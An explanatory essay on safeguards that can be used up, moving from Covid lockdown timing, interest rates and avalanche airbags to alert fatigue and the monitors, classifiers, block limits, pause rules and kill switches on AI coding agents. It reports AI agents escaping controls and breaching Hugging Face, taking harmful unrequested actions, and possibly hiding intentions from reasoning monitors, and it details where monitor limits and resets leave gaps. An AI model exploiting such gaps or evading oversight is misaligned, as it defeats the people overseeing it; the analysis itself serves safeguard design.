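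Even if people tire of restrictions, it may be better to start early. An UnHerd article argues that because the virus spreads exponentially, people who start with few infections and gradually break more rules are still at far less risk than people who start late. This is persuasive if the early restrictions bring infections to a low level and something then keeps them there, but less so for a strict 28-day limit with nothing to follow.

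Officials also misjudged how much time they had. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised the government to hold back restrictions. Under the extended rule, they assigned a high v(k) to the public's patience based on little evidence, and their estimate of g was much too low.

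The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, states that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that with earlier restrictions, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". It also found that by the time the government acted, a lockdown was inevitable and should have begun a week earlier. If earlier restrictions could have shortened the lockdown, they might also have required less patience from the public.

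*Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports the inquiry's estimate that locking down one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The article describes this as a 48% reduction, which implies about 48,000 deaths in the first wave. In 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave a similar figure of 20,000.

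The estimate comes from a model and covers only the first wave. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved by July might have died in later waves. But vaccination began in December 2020, so delaying infections could still have saved many lives.

A separate article in UnHerd (2025) argues that the figure is not credible, because a meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a single extra week could hardly have cut them by almost half. But the average effect of lockdowns in many places is a poor guide to the effect of timing in one place. If infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples them. A lockdown that begins after most of the damage is done will save few lives, and would lower the average even if early lockdowns saved many.

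The size of the effect is still uncertain. Many people cut their contacts before the law required it, and the more they would have done so anyway, the less an earlier order would have added. UnHerd also points to deaths caused by lockdowns, which should count against h. This objection matters less if an earlier lockdown would also have been shorter. The evidence that waiting led to more deaths is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the number was 23,000.

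### Interest rates close to zero

Central banks cut interest rates to encourage borrowing and spending when the economy weakens. They can't cut rates far below zero, because people would move their savings into cash. A bank whose rate is 2% therefore has only about two percentage points of cuts left, and it may seem sensible to save them for a serious recession.

In a 2019 speech, *Living Life Near the ZLB* (the "zero lower bound" on interest rates), John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that a central bank with little room to cut rates should cut sooner and faster than it otherwise would, at the first sign of trouble.

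Borrowers respond to the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If the stated rate is zero and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is −2%. If a long slump lowers expected inflation to 1%, the real rate rises to −1%, which discourages borrowing when the economy needs more of it. The bank can't offset this with another cut. Acting early may stop expected inflation from falling, and that benefit is a large part of g.

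Unlike an airbag, which deflates after it deploys, an interest rate cut keeps working. Suppose one central bank cuts from 2% to 1% at the first warning and another waits. If a severe recession follows, both can cut to zero and end up with the same rate. The bank that waited can announce a bigger cut when the recession hits, but it has gone without the benefit of lower rates until then. Saving cuts makes sense only if the size of the announcement itself matters a great deal, or if early cuts do harm.

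Cutting interest rates early can do harm if the warning is a false alarm, because cheap borrowing can push up inflation or encourage risky investments. A central bank can usually raise rates again, so this safeguard is resettable, but resetting it may take years. The US Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in December 2008 and didn't raise it until December 2015.

The Federal Reserve made three small interest rate cuts in 2019, which brought the bottom of its target range down from 2.25% to 1.5%. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, it cut the remaining 1.5 points in two steps less than two weeks apart. Without the 2019 cuts, it could have cut by 2.25 points in March, but would have reached the same floor. The earlier cuts therefore did not leave rates higher in the crisis than they would otherwise have been, though this doesn't show that they helped the economy, which was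 still growing in 2019.

### Avalanche airbags that nobody inflated

People can also save a safeguard for so long that they never use it. Some skiers in avalanche country carry a backpack with an airbag that they inflate by pulling a handle. Many models use a gas cartridge, which the owner must replace or refill after each use. Larger objects tend to rise towards the surface in moving snow, so a skier with an inflated bag is less likely to end up buried.

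In *The effectiveness of avalanche airbags* (2014), Pascal Haegeli and colleagues studied avalanche accidents from 1994 to 2012 in eight countries. After allowing for differences such as avalanche size, they estimated that an inflated airbag reduced the risk of death from 22% to 11% among people seriously caught in an avalanche. But 20% of the airbags did not inflate. In 60% of those cases, the wearer had failed to deploy the airbag. Other causes included poor maintenance and faulty equipment.

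About 12% of airbags therefore failed to inflate because of the wearer. If each of those people missed the full 11-point reduction in risk, there would be about one extra death for every 75 wearers seriously caught in an avalanche. The estimate is rough, partly because accident records tend to omit skiers who inflated the bag, escaped unhurt and reported nothing.

An avalanche can knock a skier over within seconds, and some of these wearers probably couldn't find or reach the handle. Others may have hoped to ski clear. The figures therefore don't show that wearers were saving their airbags for something worse. Hesitating is still a mistake, because a skier is very unlikely to need the airbag again before replacing the cartridge. Suppose the chance of getting seriously caught in another avalanche before then is 1 in 10,000. Ignoring the price of the cartridge and any difficulty in skiing with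 an inflated bag, the skier should pull the handle as soon as the chance of getting seriously caught in this one exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that once the snow is breaking up underfoot.

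## Do many minor alerts wear out human reviewers?

The security team that could investigate ten alerts a week was assumed to do every investigation equally well. Real reviewers may get worse as harmless alerts pile up. Each minor alert would then take up a reviewer's time and also make the reviewer more likely to miss a severe event later. Hospitals and security teams call this alert fatigue. Good evidence shows that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, but it is less clear that each alert uses up some attention that rest would restore.

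### Three reasons to miss a real alert

The simplest reason is that reviewers lack time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of security alert systems, measures this by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. That share rises with the number of alerts even if every analyst stays fully attentive.

Vigilance can also fall during a long watch. In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

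Finally, reviewers learn to expect alerts to be harmless. Someone who has opened a hundred alerts and found nothing may approve the next one without reading it, even if they are well rested and have plenty of time. Hiring more staff gives reviewers more time, and breaks may help them stay vigilant, but neither changes this expectation if nearly all the alerts are still harmless.

### When dismissing an alert is reasonable

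Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real. Let d be the share of an AI agent's commands that are dangerous, s the chance that a monitor flags a dangerous command, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Then

P(dangerous | alert) = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f).

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 commands, it raises 99 correct alerts and 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.9% of its alerts are real. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), false alarms often make up more than 95% of the alarms from real network intrusion detectors.

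A reviewer who dismisses one of these alerts will be right 98% of the time. If a proper check takes $10 of working time, dismissing the alert is also the right choice for the company if a missed dangerous command would cost it less than about $515. Above that figure, skipping the check is a mistake, but the reviewer will rarely see anything go wrong. In a day of 100 alerts, there is an 86% chance that at least one is real. If reviewers dismiss every alert, all 99 of the flagged dangerous commands will run.

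The learned expectation can be quite accurate. After 50 harmless alerts in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating rare events, gives a 1 in 52 (1.9%) chance that the next one is real, which matches the true figure. Reviewers can also reasonably ignore some weak warning signs, because a clue that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones raises the chance of danger only to about 16%.

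An order to delete the customer database is much stronger evidence of danger. If such an order were 10,000 times as common among dangerous alerts as among harmless ones, the chance of danger would be over 99%. A reviewer who reads and understands the order therefore can't use earlier false alarms to justify approving it.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command, and published the results in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving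 it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had blocked, so using both would have stopped only six more commands than using the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline explains only a small part of their failure. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 36 more of the 910 commands they missed. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, so wear from before the test could still have played a part.

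The experiment has several limits. Testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the study compares different people early and late in their sessions rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the classifier would become the default. These limits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the testers' rate may not apply to engineers working on systems they know.

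Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review prompts. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review of nursing technology, similarly notes that hospital staff may override alerts for good reasons. Users can also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. Still, the high rejection rate for plans suggests that the same people do engage when they have something substantial to judge.

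Some reviewers may read a prompt carefully and still not see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had allowed actions without being asked about each one. In 31, the prompt didn't tell them enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Rest would not help a reviewer see what the prompt leaves out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that researchers had not yet studied how developers understand and decide on individual requests, so it isn't clear how much of the testers' failure came from inattention and how much from not understanding the command.

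Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step to watch the work as a whole, rather than out of carelessness.

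### Nurses who answer some alarms late

Hospital studies observe staff doing their real jobs. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. Reviewers used the video to judge which alarms had needed action. On the general ward, only 1.0% of alarms about a patient's condition had needed it. The team also timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff in the room.

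| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses may have been slower because they were busier. The earlier alarms also came from the same patient, and a nurse who had already checked on a restless baby many times had some reason not to hurry.

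A later study at the same hospital covered 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, but on average they reached the patient in under a minute when an alarm needed action. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. If harmless alarms had slowed the nurses' response to every alarm equally, the nurses should have been slow to answer the critical ones too. They probably used other information to predict which alarms mattered.

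More recent figures from Sweden also show that staff confirmed severe alarms almost as quickly when alarms were more frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an increase of about 0.8 seconds for the most severe alarms and 21 seconds for the less severe ones. Confirming an alarm doesn't prove that the patient got the right care, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were false. The more and less severe alarms sounded different, which probably helped staff to prioritise, whereas the dangerous prompt in Anthropic's test had no comparable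 marker.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish overload from a gradual loss of sensitivity to alerts. They studied more than a million electronic reminders sent to 112 clinicians about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients or visits made no significant difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the number and usefulness of reminders matter more than how long a clinician has been seeing them.

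Surveys of nurses give some support to that view. In a 2025 study of 70 German intensive care nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and people may not judge their own fatigue well. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, published in 2026, also blamed alerts that came at the wrong moment or had little to do with their role.

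### Too little evidence from security teams

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for attacks, should be a closer comparison for people who review AI agents. But *Cry Wolf* found few quantitative experiments on how these analysts perform, and Yang, Chen and colleagues later noted in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that research on excessive alerts had relied on qualitative user studies.

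There is better evidence about where the alerts come from. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that some ways of writing detection rules create significantly more unnecessary work, for example when rules don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre reduced its workload by applying better design principles, while still covering the same threats. The smaller workload helps with analysts' lack of time, which is clearly a problem, but the result doesn't show whether their attention had declined or whether it improved when they had fewer alerts.

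### Experts who kept finding cancers

In the largest study of vigilance in real work, experts detected breast cancer at the same rate over 200 consecutive cases, which would take most of them more than two hours. The study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), used data from a trial in England in which 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women.

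The share of women the experts recalled for further tests did fall, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. These changes mainly reduced false alarms, but they could be dangerous in a task where real cases are harder to distinguish. A Norwegian study found a similar fall in recalls and a small fall in cancers detected, of about 5% over the first 100 cases.

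Most laboratory studies of vigilance use simpler tasks, and the participants know that nothing serious depends on the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies in real workplaces. Two reported a decline, while the other two, which studied radar operators and airport baggage screeners, did not. Mammogram readers are specialists who choose their own pace and breaks, and a second expert reads every case. An engineer answering a permission prompt in the middle of another task has none of these advantages. The study is therefore good evidence that people can review rare events for long sessions without detecting fewer of them, but it only weakly supports the claim that approval prompts are safe.

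### Does attention come back?

A break from warnings helps somewhat. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports a three-week field experiment with 102 Android phone users, who chose and rated apps on weekdays. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card. At first, users refused 87% of these apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, but this result was only just statistically significant, and the recovery was too small to stop the overall decline.

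These users saw about five warnings a day, which is too few to exhaust anyone. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so real warnings weren't rare. But installing a risky app never did any harm, so users may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Some may also have lost interest in the study.

Changing the look of the warnings helped more than rest. Among users who saw varied colours, symbols and animations, the refusal rate fell only to 76%. *The Fog of Warnings*, a related set of experiments, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings that resemble them, and that making the warnings look distinct reduces this effect. A permission prompt for deleting a database should therefore look different from one for listing files.

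A break of 20 minutes or more partly restored the mammogram readers' willingness to recall women for tests, but it did not help them find more cancers. Baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with the option of a break, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. These results give little reason to expect regular breaks to fix a high miss rate.

Reducing alerts saves time, but the evidence that it restores attention is mixed. The reminder study suggests that clinicians would accept more reminders if they received fewer per visit. However, a 2025 programme to reduce alarm fatigue in two intensive care units, *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, did not make responses faster, and the average response time in the general unit rose from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds. Responses were already too quick to improve much, and the analysis left out any that took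 more than 20 seconds.

Which alerts are removed also matters. In the Bayes example, if a random half of the 5,094 alerts were hidden, each remaining alert would still have a 1.9% chance of being real, and reviewers would miss about half the real ones. Cutting the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about 600 alerts, of which one in six would be real. Reviewers would have more time for each alert and more reason to read it.

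Planted test cases are another way to change what reviewers expect. Adding 456 fake dangerous commands to the original 5,094 alerts would increase the workload by only 9%, but one alert in ten would then contain something to find. Reviewers could also learn immediately when they missed a fake command. Nurses in the Philadelphia study responded faster if they had previously dealt with an alarm that needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. Finding a real problem may have renewed their attention, but the patients they responded to faster may also have been sicker.

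Direct evidence that planted cases improve detection is harder to find. Airports routinely add simulated threats to baggage scans, yet in one undercover operation screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Planted cases are more clearly useful for measurement. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to test how well a security centre identifies and investigates them. An AI developer could test its reviewers in the same way with harmless copies of dangerous commands, as long as the reviewers couldn't recognise them as copies.

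An operator can therefore treat reviewers' time as an intervention budget, but attention can't be saved in the same way. A quiet morning doesn't make a reviewer more vigilant in the afternoon, and a reviewer who never sees a real event has little reason to expect one. An operator who rations investigations should also measure how often reviewers recognise the severe events they investigate. With a reserve of six, the security team investigated 98% of severe alerts. If its analysts recognised only 60% of those as severe, the team would stop 59% of the severe events, and a larger reserve would barely help.

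## Which safeguards on AI systems can be used up?

Few safeguards on commercial AI agents are single-use like an airbag, because most can act again within seconds. But they often depend on something that can run out or be lost, such as the time of the people who answer alerts, an instruction that has to stay in the agent's memory, or a developer's willingness to leave a system switched off. Asking what triggers each safeguard, what protection remains afterwards and who resets it helps to find the weak point.

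### After Claude Code blocks a command

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The classifier can check the next command immediately, so after a false alarm the agent only has to retry once and the session continues.

The user can overrule most blocks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an approval normally covers one action, and the classifier will block the next one like it, so the safeguard stays in force after the exemption is used. A few rules hold whatever the user says, including Anthropic's built-in rule against leaking data.

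Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. These limits are meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. The session count resets only when it reaches twenty, so blocks that already caused a pause under the three-in-a-row limit still count towards it.

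The classifier's measured false-alarm rate is 0.4%, so false alarms alone would reach twenty after about 5,000 checks on average. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million checks, but they probably cluster. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, in which case it may block every attempt to reach the same server.

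Nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, so when Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code failed closed by ending the run at either limit. By late November 2026, Anthropic had changed the rule to let the agent carry on working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. Overnight jobs no longer end because of a few false alarms, but a misbehaving agent gets more attempts.

The original classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in a small test set. Suppose an agent attempted only dangerous actions like those in the set, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through. Under the old rule, the run had a 57% chance of ending before any succeeded. Without that rule, the classifier has only a 16% chance of blocking all of the first ten attempts.

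The real difference is probably smaller, because a classifier that blocks an action once will often block it again. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes tests of a different Anthropic monitor, which missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught eight in all ten. After Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

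Claude Code still fails closed in a narrower case, when Anthropic's server should check an action but returns no verdict. Claude Code then denies the action and can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

One of the safeguards in Claude Code's auto mode can disappear without ever blocking an action. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to do something, such as deploy code before a review, the classifier blocks matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find that instruction, so the instruction can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session to save space and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

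### Is the person a better check than the classifier?

When auto mode pauses, a person takes over from the classifier. In the tester study, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%, so the person may well be the weaker check.

Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users could choose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

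However, a prompt after repeated blocks is more unusual than one in a long stream of routine requests, and the user has reason to think something may be wrong. The user may also know more than the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt could catch this kind of mistake, because they know what they meant.

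A user who has just seen several false alarms may also assume the next block is another one. Anthropic did not test how often people approve a dangerous command after a fallback, so its results can't show whether the person is better or worse than the classifier at that point.

The reset is also unusually quick. Under the machine-safety rules, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, but in Claude Code a single approval both lets the action run and turns auto mode back on. If the classifier is the stronger check, restoring it quickly is an advantage, and the main risk is the one action the user has just approved.

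### Counts and allowances that refill

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar system. Codex works in a restricted part of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside that part. The rules below come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one user message.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on blocks in a row | 3 | 3 |
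| Longer limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens at a limit | The user gets permission prompts | The turn ends |
| How the longer count falls | It resets on reaching 20 | Old reviews drop out as new ones arrive |
| What an override allows | Usually one action | One retry, which the reviewer can still deny |

Claude Code and Codex differ mainly in the longer count. Claude Code adds up every block in a session, so a long enough session will reach the limit through false alarms alone. Codex counts only the blocks in the last 50 reviews, so older blocks drop out of the count whether they were false alarms or justified.

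*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer checked 720 of them and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At that denial rate of about 1%, an agent would reach a session-long limit of twenty denials after roughly 2,000 reviews. If denials were independent, the chance of ten denials in any given set of 50 reviews would be less than one in a billion. The limit would therefore rarely interrupt ordinary work, even if every denial were a false alarm.

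Rate limits also differ in how they refill. Suppose an agent may delete 100 files an hour and uses the whole allowance between 9:00 and 9:01. If the limit resets on the hour, the agent can't delete any more until 10:00, when it gets another 100 deletions at once. With a rolling window, each deletion stops counting an hour after it happened, so the agent can't delete more than 100 files in any 60 minutes. A token bucket instead adds one deletion to the allowance every 36 seconds, up to a maximum of 100.

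With a token bucket, an agent that has used its allowance can make an urgent repair within a minute, but an agent that starts with a full bucket can delete almost 200 files in the first hour. A rolling window is stricter but can leave the agent unable to act for nearly an hour.

Other allowances refill only when a person types something. A session in the Code tab of Claude's desktop app can send a limited number of messages to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. Anthropic raised the limit from 10 to 20 in November 2026. The limit ensures that somebody is present from time to time, but the user can type a new message without checking what the agents have been sending each other.

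### How long refusals and bans last

A refusal normally ends one request and leaves the user free to make another. Since 30 October 2026, however, Claude Code has retried flagged requests on another model under certain settings that restrict the choice of models, where it previously refused them. Whether the user gets an answer then depends on the second model's safeguards.

Ending a conversation has a longer effect. Claude Code gives the model a tool for this, and a user's deny rules normally can't remove the tool. However, the user can still start a new conversation. An account ban covers every conversation on the account and lasts until it expires or the provider lifts it.

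A longer-lasting response protects against more future requests, but a false alarm also does more harm. A mistaken ban may keep a user from their work for days, whereas a user whose harmless request is refused can reword it. This is a good reason to use graded responses and reserve bans for repeated or very clear misuse.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Developers also need safeguards on models they are still training. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening its monitoring and specifying when staff should pause an activity.

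OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a procedure for monitoring AI agents. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

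OpenAI's rule requires proof of safety, so an ambiguous alert leads to a pause, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would let the activity continue. Pausing when the evidence is unclear makes sense for a safeguard that people can use again. A pause today doesn't prevent another tomorrow, so there is little reason to save it, and the main downside is the interrupted work.

The rule also limits the damage if responders run out of time. Suppose each alert takes a team 20 minutes to investigate and three arrive together. The team will finish only one before the deadline, so it should pause the other two activities, even if both alerts are false. Overload then causes unnecessary pauses instead of the unread alerts it caused under the escalation budgets described earlier.

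This works only if tired or busy responders don't start dismissing alerts as false without checking them properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that sending them too many cases can reduce safety. It concludes that the systems deciding what to escalate must limit how many cases they send, partly because an attacker could flood the reviewer. Control evaluations test how well safeguards contain an AI that is trying to cause harm. They measure safety at a stated audit budget, so their results may not hold when reviewers have less time.

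Under the rule, an agent could continue for about an hour, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern, and responders then have another 30. An agent can do a great deal of harm in that time. According to Axios, OpenAI wants to develop fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. The company also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, an hour would have been quick enough, but this is OpenAI's own judgement, made after its system failed.

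After that breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models on research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could safely resume, which was much more careful than restarting everything at once. But OpenAI's account of the thirty-minute rule does not specify who may restart an activity or what evidence they need. Perez found the same gap in forty other laws, standards and policies.

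The monitor could also lose its value even if no pause uses it up. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. If they learned to anyway, the monitor would keep running but might no longer raise the alert that starts the thirty minutes. The detectors that inspect internal activity offer some protection because they don't rely on what the model writes.

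### How much should a stop switch off?

Emergency stops differ in how much they shut down. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire customer account. Axios reports that it also blocks the credentials the agent needs, such as passwords, and that the company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

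Stopping a single request does little harm if the stop was a mistake, and the operator can still stop the next one. But if the fault lies in the agent itself, this doesn't help much, because the agent can make another harmful request. Stopping the whole account prevents that but also halts every other agent. If some of those agents monitor the company for attacks, the stop could disable another safeguard, as shutting down the locomotive at Lac-Mégantic cut off the air to its brakes. An operator should therefore know in advance which protective systems a wider stop would switch off.

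The business software company ServiceNow responds in stages to triggers that start AI agents too often, beginning with warnings. Its customers can set agents to start automatically when a record meets some condition, such as when an employee reports a computer fault. A badly written condition can start an agent on the same record repeatedly, and the customer pays for each run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* defines a runaway trigger, by default, as one that starts an agent at least five times in 24 hours on each of at least 25 records. The people responsible receive an email warning on the first day, a stronger one on the second and a final one on the third.

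By default, the kill switch only sends warnings. Customers can select a setting that deactivates the trigger on the third day, but by then the trigger will have started at least 375 agent runs (25 records × 5 runs × 3 days).

When someone turns the trigger back on, the count starts again at day one. If they haven't fixed the condition, the fault can continue for another three days and at least 375 runs before the safeguard stops it again. That delay may be acceptable for a safeguard against wasted money, but it would be too long if an agent were deleting records. A more cautious design would deactivate the trigger sooner if the same fault returned shortly after a restart.

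### Do people agree on when to interrupt an agent?

All of these controls require a decision about when to act, and people may disagree about the right moment. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three annotators to read the same record of 56 actions by a coding agent. They worked separately from identical instructions and marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, rethink its approach or explain what was unclear.

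The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Two of them agreed on six actions, but all three agreed on none. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.047. The low alpha is better evidence of disagreement than the lack of a three-way match, because if the annotators had flagged the same numbers of actions at random, all three would have agreed on at least one only about a fifth of the time.

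The task was hard to explain. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded those answers and asked them to try again with clearer instructions. The study also covers only one run, in which the agent struggled but eventually fixed the bug. People might agree much more readily that an agent should stop before it deletes a database.

They also seem to agree more on whether a run needed intervention than on exactly when. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a human annotator and an automated overseer judged the same 60 whole runs. Their agreement was 0.900 on a similar scale, and they chose the same type of intervention in 28 of the 30 runs where both wanted to intervene. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference in wording may not account for all of the gap. But the gap suggests that an operator can determine fairly reliably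 whether a run went wrong, and much less reliably at which action someone should have stepped in.

Exact timing matters most for a single-use safeguard, because if it triggers early, it can't be used later. If an operator can interrupt an agent several times, interrupting a few actions too soon may only waste some work.

Modgil also tested automatic triggers. One estimated the agent's "frustration" on a scale from 0 to 1 and fired at 0.7. In five runs, the score crossed that threshold between the 12th and 21st actions and never fell back. This trigger and two similar ones fired on 39% to 83% of actions, depending on the trigger and the run. Modgil first attributed this to agents failing to recover from setbacks. According to a later correction, the software could not register recovery and the scores never decayed, so they could only rise.

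This fault is the opposite of a spent safeguard because the trigger never stops firing. If the trigger controlled a single-use stop, it would use up the stop the first time the score crossed the threshold. If it sent alerts to a reviewer, the reviewer would quickly learn to ignore them. A resettable safeguard therefore needs a signal that can fall back below the threshold and a mechanism that can act more than once.

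Language models were also unreliable judges of timing. A small model that assessed the agent's actions one by one never recommended an interruption. A larger model recommended that the agent rethink its approach at 6 actions in one test and at 13 in another with the same settings.

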